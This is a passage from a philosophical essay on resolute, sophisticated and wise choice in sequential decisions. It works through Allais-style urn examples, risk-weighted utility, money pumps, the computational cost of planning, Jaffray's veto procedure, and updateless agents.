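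A resolute theorist can reply that the agent faces different questions at 8:55 and 9:05. At 8:55 it is choosing between whole gambles, and part of the value of each lies in branches it may never reach. The plan to take A is attractive because it guarantees $1 million whichever ball is drawn, and that guarantee depends on the orange balls as well as the white ones. At 9:05 the agent knows the ball is white and is deciding only what to do in that branch, so its answer need not match the one it gave for the whole gamble.

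In everyday planning, the two questions seem to coincide. Someone who decides to take an umbrella if it rains imagines the rain and asks what would be best, without considering what she would do if it were sunny. A resolute theorist can explain this by saying that what happens on sunny days rarely affects how much people mind getting wet. An expected utility maximizer could say the same about every plan. The examples that make Weatherson's principle attractive therefore don't show whether it holds for an agent that cares about its overall spread of risks.

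Weatherson recognizes that violating his principle doesn't expose anyone to a money pump or a sure loss, so he charges violators only with inconsistency. The resolute theorist has a good reply, because planning for a white ball and having one may raise different questions with different answers. But if they do, the agent at 9:05 faces the second question, and the theorist still has to explain why it should act on its answer to the first.

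### Resoluteness as an ability

Rabinowicz takes a middle position. He thinks resoluteness is a desirable ability but not one that reason requires. People have it in different degrees, and it tends to be stronger over short periods than over long ones. Training can improve it, and some of the differences between people may be genetic. On his view, whether a decision is rational depends on the agent's beliefs and values at the time. An agent that can't control its future choices must take this into account, but lacking that control doesn't make it irrational.

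In Rabinowicz's proposal, wise choice, the agent considers every plan that the tree allows and asks whether it would carry out each plan after adopting it. The agent treats only the plans it would carry out as feasible, and picks the best of them.

At the urn, a wise agent that trusts itself to take A after planning to do so behaves like a resolute one. It buys no order and has a prospect worth 1. If it knows that it will give in, it behaves like a sophisticated agent and will pay up to 0.0149 for an order. The idea extends naturally to an agent that isn't sure. Let *t* be the chance that it abandons its plan after a white ball. Its overall chance of nothing is then 0.01*t* and its chance of $5 million is 0.10*t*, so the prospect of relying on itself is worth

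(1 − 0.01*t*)² + 0.5(0.10*t*)².

With an even chance of giving in, this is about 0.9913, and the agent will pay up to 0.0087 for an order. The fee measures how much the agent loses by lacking self-control. The value of self-control rises and falls with the stakes, as one would expect of an ability.

Rabinowicz supports his view by comparing an agent to a married couple who share their possessions but trade independently. The wife ranks *y* above *x* and *x* above *z*, while her husband ranks *z* above *y*. A trader can charge the wife to exchange *x* for *y*, the husband to exchange *y* for *z*, and the wife to exchange *z* for *x*. The couple then has *x* again but less money, although neither has cyclic preferences and each trade was reasonable for the person who made it. They would do better to coordinate, but failing to do so doesn't make either of them irrational. Rabinowicz thinks the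 same is true of one person's choices at different times.

The comparison fits Ulysses better than it fits the agent at the urn. The husband and wife disagree about which things are better, as Ulysses does with his later self. The agent at the urn has the same attitude to risk throughout, and it can see at 8:55 that this attitude will make it undo its plan. Gustafsson would say that the fault therefore lies in the attitude. Still, Rabinowicz's position avoids the hardest part of McClennen's, which is showing that an agent that prefers B must take A. Rabinowicz needs only to claim that if planning to take A makes the agent willing to take it, the agent may rely on this when it plans.

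### Resolve as the unity of a self

Piper defends resolute choice, but in the chapter on McClennen in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, she argues that he was wrong to make its justification depend on benefits to the earlier and later selves. In her example, Phoebe resolves to drive her sick friend Timothy to the hospital. When the time comes, she is inclined to pay a limousine service instead, which would be less of a burden overall, though nothing has changed and she has learned nothing new. Piper holds that Phoebe still has a reason to drive him, because acting on her resolves keeps her experience consistent over time and so preserves a unified self. Piper considers this a requirement of reason, comparable to what Kant called a law, and not a taste Phoebe happens to have.

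If Piper is right, the agent at the urn has a reason to take A even when no orders are on sale and its later self gains nothing. McClennen's and Gauthier's arguments offer the weakest support for this choice in that case. Piper's account also requires fewer psychological capacities than McClennen's. She argues that his notions of commitment and coordination already presuppose simpler abilities to evaluate options and to remember.

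The example of Phoebe may appeal partly because it involves Timothy, however. A sick person might reasonably prefer a friend to a hired driver, and if Phoebe told him that she would come, he has a claim on her. The urn agent's choice affects no such person. Unity over time also doesn't obviously favour taking A. A sophisticated agent never breaks a resolve, since it makes only those that it will keep. It also chooses B over A whenever it faces the two, whatever the other balls would have paid, which is another way of being consistent over time. Piper's argument gives an agent a reason to keep a plan that it has adopted, but doesn't show that it should have adopted a plan that its later self would want to abandon.

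## Is a resolute agent still maximizing something?

With the urn that pays $1 million for an orange ball, the resolute risk-weighted agent takes A after a white ball, though it values B more highly. It may seem to have stopped maximizing anything. Three different claims are at issue:

- The agent ranks whole plans and carries out one that no other plan outranks.
- Its ranking has an expected-utility form, so that some assignment of utilities to sums of money reproduces it.
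- Each of its later choices maximizes expected utility among the options still open.

The agent maximizes risk-weighted utility among plans. It values the plan to take A at 1 and the plan to take B at 0.9851, and it carries out the plan to take A. An agent that gives up independence still has something to maximize. The forum post *On The Independence Axiom* points out that the other axioms still guarantee a function that ranks prospects.

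That function doesn't have an expected-utility form, since no utilities for money can rank gamble 1 above gamble 2 and also gamble 3 above gamble 4. The agent's later choices don't maximize expected utility either. It takes A after a white ball, although by its own utilities A has an expected utility of only 1 and B has about 1.36. Different utilities wouldn't help, because the same agent takes B after a white ball if an orange one would have paid nothing. Its options at 9:05 are the same with both urns, so no utilities for money could make A better in one case and B better in the other.

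The sophisticated risk-weighted agent is almost the opposite. If no orders are on sale, it ends up with a plan it ranks second, but it takes B with both urns, as an expected utility maximizer with the same utilities would.

### When resolute and sophisticated agents act alike

For an expected utility maximizer, the three claims are normally either all true or all false. Improving one branch of a plan while the others stay the same always improves the whole plan. So if the agent can combine any continuation at one node with any continuation at another, its best plan consists of the choices that a sophisticated agent expects to make. A resolute and a sophisticated expected utility maximizer therefore act alike if they break ties the same way.

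The argument needs three further assumptions. The first is that the agent updates by conditionalization. Suppose it overreacts to a white ball and gives B only an even chance of paying $5 million, instead of 10/11. It plans to take B, because gamble 2 is worth 1.04, but at 9:05 it values B at 0.75 and wants A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory reports a related result by Brian Skyrms, that a sophisticated expected utility maximizer who plans to update other than by conditionalization will, in certain contrived trees, choose a strategy that is sure to do worse than another.

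Utilities must also stay the same over time, as they do not for Ulysses. The chance of reaching a node must not depend on what the agent plans to do there. Kavka's toxin puzzle breaks this last condition. In the puzzle, an agent gets a million dollars if it intends tonight to drink a toxin tomorrow that would make it ill for a day. Suppose the million has utility 1 and the illness has utility −0.01. An agent that will drink can sincerely intend to, so it gets the million and ends up with 0.99. A sophisticated agent foresees that by morning the money will be settled and drinking will only make it ill, so it can't form the intention and gets nothing. Resolute choice can therefore matter even to someone who accepts independence.

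*On The Independence Axiom* also treats an investor who maximizes the long-run growth of wealth as a resolute chooser. Suppose each round of an investment multiplies everything the investor owns by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances. Average wealth rises by 5% a round, but a gain and a loss together leave 90% of the original sum, so the investor declines to invest. In this setting, maximizing growth means maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth, which is a form of expected utility. A sophisticated investor with the same utility function would therefore make the same choices without resolve. The post is right that the function changes with the setting. When gains add instead of multiplying, the same investor maximizes expected wealth, and no single utility function fits its choices in both settings.

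### Writing the plan into the outcome

A defender of expected utility may answer that the outcomes at the urn are described too coarsely. On this view, the resolute agent gets "$1 million, having kept to my plan" at 9:05, rather than just "$1 million". In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson calls this way of being resolute the Fine-Grained Approach.

We can measure how much the agent would have to care about keeping its plan by adding a bonus to the utility of every outcome it reaches by doing so. At 9:05, A is worth 1 plus the bonus and B is worth 15/11, so the agent takes A if the bonus is larger than 4/11 (about 0.36). With the other urn, the bonus only strengthens its reason to take B. One utility function over the finer outcomes now fits both later choices.

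But the bonus doesn't explain why the agent planned to take A. An agent that will keep whichever plan it adopts gets the same bonus from both, so the plan to take B still has the higher expected utility, by 1.04 to 1. Also, a bonus of fixed size keeps the agent to its plan only when little is at stake. If every prize were worth ten times as much to the agent, the bonus would have to exceed 3.6.

To reproduce the agent's ranking of plans, the descriptions of outcomes must also include something about risk. A common proposal, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to the philosopher John Broome, is that winning nothing is worse for someone who could have had a sure prize. If this worse outcome has a utility of −*d*, Gamble 2 is worth 1.04 − 0.01*d*, which is less than 1 if *d* is greater than 4. Regret must therefore lower the agent's utility by more than four times as much as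 going from nothing to $1 million would raise it.

An agent with such strong regret doesn't need to be resolute. After a white ball it values B at (15 − *d*)/11, which is less than 1, so it wants A both before and after the draw. If an orange ball pays nothing, the agent can still secure $1 million after a white one, and would feel the same regret if it took B and lost. So it plans to take A in that case too and ends up with gamble 4, although it would pick gamble 3 if a single draw settled everything. The new description therefore fits an agent that behaves differently from the resolute one.

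One could instead describe every outcome by the whole gamble it belongs to, for example "$1 million as part of gamble 1". Buchak calls this global individuation. It makes the resolute agent an expected utility maximizer, but it would do the same for almost any agent, because no two gambles would share an outcome. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak rejects Pettigrew's claim that expected utility theory can capture risk-weighted preferences.

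Describing outcomes more finely also creates options that make no sense, as "nothing, with regret" did in Hammond's framework. Leonard Savage's version of expected utility theory requires the agent to rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states, which would then include options that give "$1 million, having kept to my plan" to someone who never made a plan.

### When do two outcomes differ?

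Broome illustrated the need for a limit on splitting outcomes with Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. Maurice can explain that staying at home is cowardly only when the alternative is mountaineering. If we treat the two ways of staying at home as different outcomes, his preferences no longer form a cycle. But if anyone may split outcomes whenever doing so removes a cycle, transitivity doesn't rule out any preferences.

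Broome distinguishes two outcomes if and only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice's defence then depends on whether it is rational to care about cowardice. Gustafsson similarly treats two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between getting one for sure and getting the other for sure. Both rules require a view about what people may rationally care about, and Gustafsson accepts that this departs from a purely formal decision theory.

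Gustafsson argues that it is irrational to care about keeping a plan for its own sake. Suppose the professor in the Upfront Money Pump plans to refuse every offer and keep A. At the last offer he can exchange A for C, which he prefers, but he refuses because he would rather keep to his plan. In Gustafsson's view, having made a plan does not by itself give him a reason to follow it. Leaving that fact aside, the professor prefers C now, and when he made the plan he already preferred that he choose C over A at this point.

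The last part of this argument doesn't apply to the agent at the urn. At 8:55, whether or not it has adopted a plan, it wants to take A if a white ball is drawn, because taking A would guarantee it $1 million. Unlike the professor, it has an earlier preference that favours the choice. Gustafsson can still answer that this preference no longer counts at 9:05, but resolute theorists reject that assumption.

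Someone might instead care about not being money-pumped. In the standard pump, the professor at the last offer holds B and can pay to get A back. If he refuses only because he could once have kept A for free, Gustafsson thinks he is letting a sunk cost influence him. One reply is that in the Upfront Money Pump the fee comes first, while A is still free, so no cost is sunk. Gustafsson answers that the professor knows he would go on to exchange A for B if he refused to pay, so he should regard A as already lost. This answer assumes that the professor won't keep to a plan of refusing. It works against someone who only dislikes being pumped, but adds nothing against someone who also cares about keeping plans.

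Other writers are more permissive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry allows that an agent may attach great importance to honouring its commitments, and says that the outcomes should then reflect this. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, defends moderate Humeanism against Broome's argument. On this view, any coherent set of preferences is rationally acceptable. It seems too strict to call a person irrational for valuing constancy, since people want many things for no further reason. But if we allow every such preference, saying that a resolute agent maximizes expected utility tells us very little. Some theorists accept this and treat expected utility as a way of organizing a description of what someone wants, not as a standard that the person could fail to meet.

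### Are gambles ends or only means?

Johanna Thoma defends agents with Allais preferences without redescribing their outcomes. In *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018), she starts from the idea that an agent can be instrumentally irrational only in its choice of means, not in its ends. She then asks whether only preferences between outcomes set the agent's ends, or whether preferences between prospects do too.

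Her example is Frieda, who has the Allais preferences and, unlike the risk-weighted agent, prefers A to B when choosing directly between them. When an orange ball pays nothing, Frieda therefore favours B before the draw but takes A after a white ball is drawn. She ends up with gamble 4 instead of gamble 3.

Suppose preferences between prospects do set Frieda's ends. If these are her preferences between the prospects still open to her, she serves her ends by taking A after a white ball, even though she fails to bring about the prospect she wanted earlier. If they are her preferences between the prospects that were open at the start, she should take B, because that makes it true that the prospect she faced at the start was gamble 3. She still prefers gamble 3 to gamble 4 after the draw, so she isn't tied to an outdated preference. On this second reading, a resolute agent serves its present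 ends when it keeps its plan.

Hammond's argument requires Frieda to choose the best prospect open to her at each node and to end up with what she would have chosen if she had settled everything in advance. Thoma argues that each requirement is attractive on only one of these two accounts of her ends, and that neither account supports both. If both sets of preferences count, Frieda has conflicting ends and must find a compromise. Instrumental rationality doesn't require her to remove the conflict by changing what she wants.

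If agents can treat prospects as ends, however, instrumental rationality can't even require them to avoid dominated options. Someone with a strong enough desire for certainty could choose a sure outcome over a gamble that does better in every state. Someone who tosses a coin to decide which of two friends gets some candy might refuse to add a free extra piece if only one of them could win it.

If only preferences between outcomes determine Frieda's ends, she is open to a serious criticism. Like other sophisticated agents at the urn, she would pay for a binding order, in her case for B. Whichever ball she draws, she would then get less than if she had refused the order and taken B.

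But an agent's preferences between outcomes don't fully settle which risks to take. Thoma imagines the Cookie Monster, who wants only cookies and likes them all equally. He can keep 40 cookies or give them up for a 50% chance of 100. Either choice seems reasonable, because neither clearly serves his desire for cookies better. Giving up 99 cookies for the same chance would be too extreme. Thoma concludes that, apart from such extremes and violations of dominance, we should presume that any attitude to risk is permissible until someone shows otherwise.

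If she is right, Frieda doesn't have to act on her preference for A over B. She can refuse the order and then take either B, as a resolute agent would, or A. Both courses avoid the sure loss, and neither requires separable preferences. So if prospects are ends, the dynamic argument can't show that Frieda's behaviour is irrational. If only outcomes are ends, it can show that her behaviour is irrational, but not that she must adopt separable preferences to correct it.

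Ulysses can't use this defence, because the song changes his preferences between outcomes. To sail on, he would have to act against the ends he has at the time.

Thoma's argument also answers Gustafsson's complaint that a resolute agent acts against its own preference. If only outcomes are ends, a preference between two gambles reflects one permissible way of pursuing those ends, and the agent may pursue them in another way. Critics can object that an agent who prefers gamble B to gamble A judges B to be the better means, and that it is irrational to choose what one judges to be the worse means. They would then have to explain what makes B better, since the agent's ends don't determine which gamble is better.

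However, her defence gives McClennen less than he wanted. If preferences between prospects don't bind Frieda after the draw, they don't bind her before it either, so she need not adopt the plan she ranks highest. Resolute choice is then one of several acceptable ways to avoid a sure loss.

### Valuing chances for their own sake

In *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, Bradley and Stefánsson let agents value chances in themselves, which Thoma regards as a drawback. Chances here are objective probabilities, not degrees of belief. They start from Peter Diamond's 1967 example, in which tossing a coin for a good seems better than giving it outright to either of two people, as with Machina's mother and her treat. They explain this by supposing that a 50% chance of the good is worth more than half as much as getting it for certain, so giving each person a 50% chance is worth more than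 giving one person the good and the other nothing.

They then add a third person. A benefactor can give this person the good outright or toss a coin between the other two, with a small loss to whoever wins. Fairness favours the toss, although the outcome is slightly worse whichever way the coin lands. After the toss, the benefactor could still give the good to the third person and avoid the loss.

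Bradley and Stefánsson argue that she should honour the toss. It benefited two people by giving each of them a real chance, and she would destroy that benefit by ignoring the result. Keeping her plan is therefore the best thing she can do at that point. They describe this as an instance of Rabinowicz's wise choice. She violates separability if the outcome descriptions include only who gets the good, but not if they also include what chances people had.

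Bradley and Stefánsson don't extend this defence to the Allais preferences. After a white ball is drawn, someone who wants to avoid risk or regret can do so by taking A, whatever an orange ball would have paid. Such a person should therefore plan to take A with both urns, and give up reduction instead of separability. This person prefers gamble 3 when one draw settles everything, but gamble 4 when they can choose after the first draw. Bradley and Stefánsson treat the Ellsberg preferences similarly, because news about the urn changes which chances the agent knows.

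This account fits Frieda better than the risk-weighted agent, which prefers B after a white ball and so isn't simply trying to eliminate risk. It also makes resolute choice harder to defend in the urn case. A defender could say that at 8:55 the plan to take A gave the agent a guarantee of $1 million, which taking B would destroy, just as ignoring the coin would destroy a fair chance. But the fair chance benefited other people, who may still have a claim to it, while the guarantee benefited only the agent, which at 9:05 would rather give it up.

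In related work, the two philosophers extended Richard Jeffrey's version of expected utility theory, in which agents assign desirability to propositions instead of sums of money. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they added propositions about chances, so a 1% rise in the chance of winning nothing can matter more when that chance was previously zero. An agent with Allais preferences can then count as maximizing desirability, but the things it values now include the chances themselves.

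### Would the agent choose its own rule?

An agent can also use its decision rule to judge the rule itself. Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, calls a decision theory self-recommending if it permits its own adoption when an agent uses it to choose a decision theory. He shows that many alternatives to expected utility theory fail this test, and argues that this counts against them.

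In *Choosing How to Choose*, Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek consider an agent that is unsure which decisions it will face. They find that, for some forms of this uncertainty, theories that accommodate attitudes to risk undermine themselves. Such a theory recommends a choice for each decision but also implies that the agent is not permitted to adopt the strategy of making those choices.

In the example of the urn that pays $1 million for an orange ball, the agent doesn't know at 8:55 whether it will have to choose between A and B. If its strategy is to maximize risk-weighted utility in whatever decision arises, it will take B after a white ball, even though it ranks a strategy of taking A higher at 8:55.

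A resolute agent avoids this because it applies risk-weighted utility to whole plans, and the plan it ranks highest is to take A. This success doesn't support risk-weighted utility, though, since any ranking puts its own best plan first.

The objection returns if the agent starts planning too late. *Choosing from a point of view* (Pettigrew 2025), a lecture based on the joint work, describes two bets on a tennis match. Each costs £1. One pays £3 if a player wins, and the other pays £3 if she loses. Suppose her chances are even and the agent has *r*(*p*) = *p*² and values each pound equally. It values either bet on its own at −1 + 0.25 × 3 = −0.25, and would refuse it. Both bets together guarantee a profit of £1. An agent that knows of both offers in advance will plan to accept them, but if the second comes as a surprise, it may refuse both.

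At the urn, too, an agent that starts planning only when it holds a white ball will take B, although at 8:55 it would have wanted to take A. To reliably avoid undermining itself, a resolute agent would have to include every decision it might face in a single plan and start as early as possible. An expected utility maximizer that meets the conditions on updating, utilities and chances can start planning at any node and still make the choices an earlier plan would have prescribed.

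## How would a resolute agent find its plan and carry it out?

A resolute agent has to compare complete plans, and even a small decision tree can contain a great many. An expected utility maximizer can avoid most of these comparisons by folding back the tree from its last choices to its first. If an agent violates independence, this method can discard part of the best plan before the agent has compared any complete plans.

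### Why folding back can miss the best plan

Folding back relies on Bellman's principle of optimality, under which every part of an optimal plan is optimal in the subtree where it applies. *Identifying Subtree Perfectness in Decision Trees* (Huntley and Troffaes, 2012) studies a version of this property derived from subgame perfectness in game theory. Risk-weighted utility violates the principle at the urn that pays $1 million for an orange ball. The best plan there is to take A, but the best continuation after a white ball is B.

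Folding back may discard moves that are valuable only in combination. Fargier, Jeantet and Spanjaard, in *Resolute Choice in Sequential Decision Problems with Multiple Priors*, give an example with an urn in which a third of the balls are red and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportions. A fair coin is tossed, and the agent chooses between betting on red and black if it lands heads, or between red and yellow if it lands tails. A winning bet pays 1 on black or yellow but slightly less on red, say 0.97. The agent values each option by its lowest expected payout across the urn's possible contents.

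After heads, red is worth about 0.323 and black is worth 0, because there may be no black balls. After tails, yellow is worth 0 for the same reason. Folding back therefore selects red both times, but this is not the best of the four plans:

| Plan | Lowest expected payout |
|---|---|
| Red on heads, red on tails | 0.323 |
| Black on heads, yellow on tails | 0.333 |
| Red on heads, yellow on tails | 0.162 |
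| Black on heads, red on tails | 0.162 |

Fewer black balls means more yellow ones, so betting on black after heads and yellow after tails wins with probability 1/3 whatever the mix of black and yellow.

### How many plans are there?

Comparing complete plans avoids this mistake, but the number of plans grows very quickly. Suppose each choice node offers two moves, and each move leads to a chance node with two possible results. A plan then consists of one move at the start and a further plan for each of that move's two results. Adding a round of choice therefore squares the number of plans and then doubles it.

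| Rounds of choice | Choice nodes | Plans |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 |
| 3 | 21 | 128 |
| 4 | 85 | 32,768 |
| 5 | 341 | 2,147,483,648 |

With ten rounds, the number of plans has 308 digits. An expected utility maximizer could still find its best plan by folding back, which takes time roughly proportional to the size of the tree.

A search for the best plan needn't examine every plan. *Computing rank dependent utility in graphical models for sequential decision problems* presents a branch-and-bound procedure for the family of rules that includes risk-weighted utility. The procedure discards a group of plans once it can show that none of them beats the best plan found so far. But the problem is NP-hard, so a method that was fast in every case would also give fast solutions to many other problems that researchers believe have none.

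When the probabilities are unknown, Fargier and colleagues prove that even calculating the value of a single plan is NP-hard. Folding back is valid if the range of probabilities at each chance node doesn't depend on the probabilities elsewhere, and in that case their program solved trees of about two million nodes in 43 seconds on average. Without this condition, it could not reliably solve trees of 2,047 nodes within 1,000 seconds when each probability could vary by 0.5.

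Some rules that allow the Allais preferences are much easier to use. Gilbert and Spanjaard (2017), in *Complexity of Solving Decision Trees with Skew-Symmetric Bilinear Utility*, study weighted expected utility, which assigns two numbers, *u* and *w*, to each outcome. A prospect's value is its average *u* divided by its average *w*. In their example, the agent has a 75% chance of getting nothing and a 25% chance of getting to choose between $3,000 for sure and an 80% chance of $4,000. If it gets to choose, it values the sure $3,000 at 0.808 and the gamble at 0.8. But at the start, it values the plan to gamble at 0.2 and the plan to take the $3,000 at 0.152.

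The agent can find its plan by folding back with a different utility function, since folding back with the original one would select the wrong plan. It takes any plan, calculates its value λ, and folds back using *u* − λ*w* as an ordinary utility function. Another plan has a value above λ exactly when its average of *u* − λ*w* is positive, so the agent finds a better plan if there is one. Starting from the plan to take $3,000, with λ = 0.152, it finds the plan to gamble, which has a value of 0.2. Folding back with λ = 0.2 gives the same plan, so the search ends. On trees with ten rounds of choice and 349,525 choice nodes, this method took about a second.

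The shortcut works because weighted expected utility satisfies betweenness. If two prospects have the same ratio of average *u* to average *w*, any mixture of them has that ratio too. Gul and Lantto showed that an agent that respects betweenness behaves like an expected utility maximizer within any one tree. Risk-weighted utility violates betweenness, so a risk-weighted agent can't use this shortcut.

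### Jaffray's procedure

The decision theorist Jean-Yves Jaffray proposed a more modest form of resolute choice in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (1998). His procedure uses some folding back and doesn't assume that the agent will always follow its first plan.

Jaffray assigns a self to each choice node. Each self ranks the possible continuations without regard to the rest of the tree, so without cooperation the agent would be sophisticated. In a follow-up paper, *Rational Decision Making With Imprecise Probabilities* (1999), Jaffray explains that a self is the part of the agent's present mind that looks after its interests at a later node, not a future person. Selves in one mind can't hide their intentions from each other, which should make cooperation easier than between players in a game. Their common aim is to avoid dominated plans.

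At a minimum, each self could promise to make only moves that belong to some undominated plan. Jaffray calls this justifiable choice. It stops the agent from paying a money pump's fee or paying to avoid information, but the agent may still combine moves from different undominated plans into a dominated one.

Gustafsson's pump for the Allais preferences illustrates the problem if we call a plan dominated when another plan gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of utility and a better chance of reaching some. Refusing every offer dominates paying the exploiter to go away. Trading on heads only and trading on tails only are both undominated, so the promise permits either trade. The risk-weighted agent's later selves then make both trades, which leaves the agent with the same chances as refusing every offer, less a fee. At the start, making both trades is worth 0.30175 and paying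 the exploiter is worth 0.30275, so the promise has made the agent worse off than if it had paid.

Jaffray therefore asks each self to accept some loss by its own ranking. The follow-up paper sets out the procedure as a series of vetoes:

1. The agent generates a set of undominated plans. It gives every state a positive weight and folds back the tree to find the plan with the highest weighted payout. No plan can dominate this one, since a dominating plan would have a higher weighted payout. Other weights may produce other plans.
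2. The agent removes every move that belongs to none of these plans.
3. Each self at the last choice nodes finds the best continuation that the remaining plans offer there. It vetoes any plan whose continuation is worse than this by more than a fixed tolerance.
4. The agent discards the vetoed plans and repeats the third step at the choice nodes before these, continuing back towards the start.
5. At the start, the agent chooses the surviving plan that it ranks highest. If no plan survives, the procedure has failed.

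In the first step, the agent can find optimal plans by folding back, because weighted payouts add up across branches. If the probabilities are known, it can instead maximize expected utility with various increasing utility functions, which excludes plans that are dominated in the stricter sense used for the pump. In the later steps, the agent works backwards only to determine the order of the vetoes, and it still compares whole plans at the start.

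Suppose the agent facing Gustafsson's pump has come up with three plans: refuse every offer, trade only on heads, or trade only on tails. By the later selves' rankings, refusing to trade is worse than trading by 0.0009 on heads and by 0.0129 on tails. If each self tolerates a loss of 0.001, the self on heads vetoes nothing, and the self on tails vetoes the two plans that refuse its trade. The remaining plan, to trade only on tails, is the resolute agent's plan. If each self tolerates a loss of only 0.0005, both insist on trading. None of the three plans includes both trades, so every plan is vetoed and the procedure fails.

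### What the compromise costs

When the procedure succeeds, the agent follows an undominated plan, but this need not be the plan it ranks highest at the start. Jaffray notes that if the selves tolerate a loss of any size, the agent gets the plan it judges best at the start. Even then, it can choose only from the plans it has generated, and weighted payouts don't generate every undominated plan. The tolerance also requires all the selves to measure their losses on the same scale.

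An agent whose later selves tolerate too little loss may do worse by its own initial ranking than a sophisticated agent. Suppose a clerk at the urn sells binding orders for A at 0.01 in utility. Buying an order is dominated by refusing and then taking A, so the procedure rules out buying. But taking A after a white ball means a loss of 0.24 for the later self. If the later self won't tolerate that loss, it vetoes the plan, and the agent ends up with gamble 2, worth 0.9851. A sophisticated agent would buy the order and end up with 0.99. Avoiding dominated plans therefore benefits this agent only if its later self will accept the 0.24 loss.

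Later methods weigh the selves' losses differently. Gilbert and Spanjaard report that Nielsen and Jaffray proposed in 2006 to remove every plan that looks much worse than the best available at some node, and then choose from the rest at the start. In *Sequential Decision Making with Rank Dependent Utility*, Jeantet, Perny and Spanjaard (2012) look for a plan that does well when judged from the start and gives the agent little incentive to deviate later. They do this by minimizing the largest weighted loss among the selves. Unlike a series of vetoes, this always yields a plan, though a self that bears a large loss may not carry it out. All these methods need the whole tree in advance, so they don't work for the enlivened trees that Hammond describes.

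### What do a resolute agent's choices reveal?

Economists usually infer preferences from choices, but Jaffray points out that this is difficult in a decision tree. An observer sees only the moves on the path that chance produced, and has to ask what the agent would have done on the others. The agent also controls only its next move, so it may not prefer the continuation it ends up following. For example, a sophisticated agent at the urn takes B after a white ball, although at 8:55 it would have signed for A.

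The observer could instead ask which complete continuation the agent would choose at a node if it could fix all its later choices there. For a resolute agent, the answer still depends on the other branches of the tree. The risk-weighted agent takes B if the observer offers A and B on their own, but takes A if the observer leaves the orange balls in place, with $1 million for drawing one.

Jaffray accepts that choosing between such tests is somewhat arbitrary. He treats isolated choices as evidence of the agent's intrinsic preferences, and choices within a tree as the result of further deliberation. On this view, Gustafsson is right to object that a resolute agent that takes A acts against its intrinsic preference. Someone who infers the agent's preference from the whole tree, as Machina would, can deny that the agent acts against its preference.

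### Resolute choice as a bargain

In Jaffray's account, the selves accept losses for a common aim. Lotito's *Resolute Choice in interaction* instead treats resolute choice as a bargain from which every self gains. If the selves don't cooperate, they get the sophisticated outcome, so a resolute agent aims for one they all prefer. This follows McClennen's argument from cooperation between selves, so in the urn example a bargain is possible only when binding orders are for sale.

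Selves with different preferences resemble different people, so the model also applies to games. In Lotito's game, one player, whom we can call Anna, can stop at once or pass the move to Ben. Ben can then stop or pass it back, and if he passes, Anna chooses between two final outcomes, keeping a prize or sharing it. In one version, the players rank the outcomes as follows, from best to worst:

- Anna: she keeps the prize, she shares it, she stops, Ben stops.
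- Ben: Anna shares the prize, Anna stops, he stops, Anna keeps the prize.

Anna would keep the prize if she got the chance. Ben foresees this and would stop, so Anna stops at once. Both would have preferred to share it. For that to happen, Ben has to pass and risk his worst outcome, and Anna has to share when she would rather keep the prize. The same tree could describe one person whose preferences change at the second choice and then change back.

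Lotito examines 72 combinations of preferences in which each player's favourite is one of the last two outcomes. In 36 of them, myopic players reach a different outcome from sophisticated ones. These divide as follows:

| Outcomes that both players prefer to the sophisticated one | Combinations |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| One | 14 |
| Two | 2 |

In 20 combinations, the players have nothing to bargain over. Myopic players also reach the better outcome in four of the 14 combinations that have only one. The economist Paul Grout had found it odd that players could all do worse by correctly foreseeing each other's moves. Lotito suggests interpreting such cases as resolute choice. That interpretation fits the outcome but may not fit the players' reasoning, since myopic players may reach that outcome without any agreement.

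When both players prefer either of two outcomes to the sophisticated one, they need a way to choose between the two. Lotito suggests the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the players' gains over what they would get without an agreement. If one outcome gives them gains of 3 and 1, and the other gains of 2 and 4, the products are 3 and 8, so they aim for the second. Changing the unit of one player's utility multiplies both products by the same number, so the method, unlike Jaffray's tolerance, doesn't require a common scale. But Nash's solution assumes that agreements are binding, so although it can identify a target for resolute players, it gives Anna no reason to share the prize once Ben has passed.

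### Resolute and updateless agents

A resolute agent carries out a plan that it adopted earlier, while an updateless agent doesn't need to have adopted one. Whenever an updateless agent acts, it works out which policy (a specification of what to do for everything it might observe) would have been best from a standpoint before it had its evidence, and follows that policy.

When an orange ball pays $1 million at Raiffa's urn, the resolute risk-weighted agent and an updateless agent with the same attitude to risk both take A after a white ball. The resolute agent does so because it planned to, and the updateless agent because A is the better policy from the standpoint of 8:55.

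They may differ in a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging. Someone who can predict your choices perfectly tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks you for $100. If it lands heads, she pays you $10,000, but only if she predicted that you would pay on tails. You first hear of the game when she tells you that the coin has landed tails.

A resolute agent has no plan for this situation. It may treat the request as a new problem and refuse, since paying gains it nothing now. An updateless agent that maximizes expected money will pay, because before the toss a policy of paying had an expected value of $4,950 (half of $10,000 minus half of $100). If the resolute agent had known about the game before the prediction, it could have made the same calculation, planned to pay and kept to its plan.

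However, an updateless agent need not maximize expected utility. Suppose heads pays only $200. The policy of paying then has an expected value of $50, but a risk-weighted agent with *r*(*p*) = *p*² that values each dollar equally assigns it −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −$25. This agent rejects the policy even when it evaluates it before the toss.

The difference between resolute and updateless choice depends on whether an actual commitment matters. McClennen allowed that an agent may be guided by what it would have resolved to do, and a resolute agent guided this way may also pay the $100. But it can't justify paying by an agreement between its selves, because before the toss it didn't know there was anything to agree on.

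## Are people naive, sophisticated or resolute?

A method for finding a good plan helps only people who can carry the plan out. Economists' experiments on whether people do so have produced conflicting results, partly because it is hard to observe whether a person is naive, sophisticated or resolute.

### Why choices alone don't reveal a type

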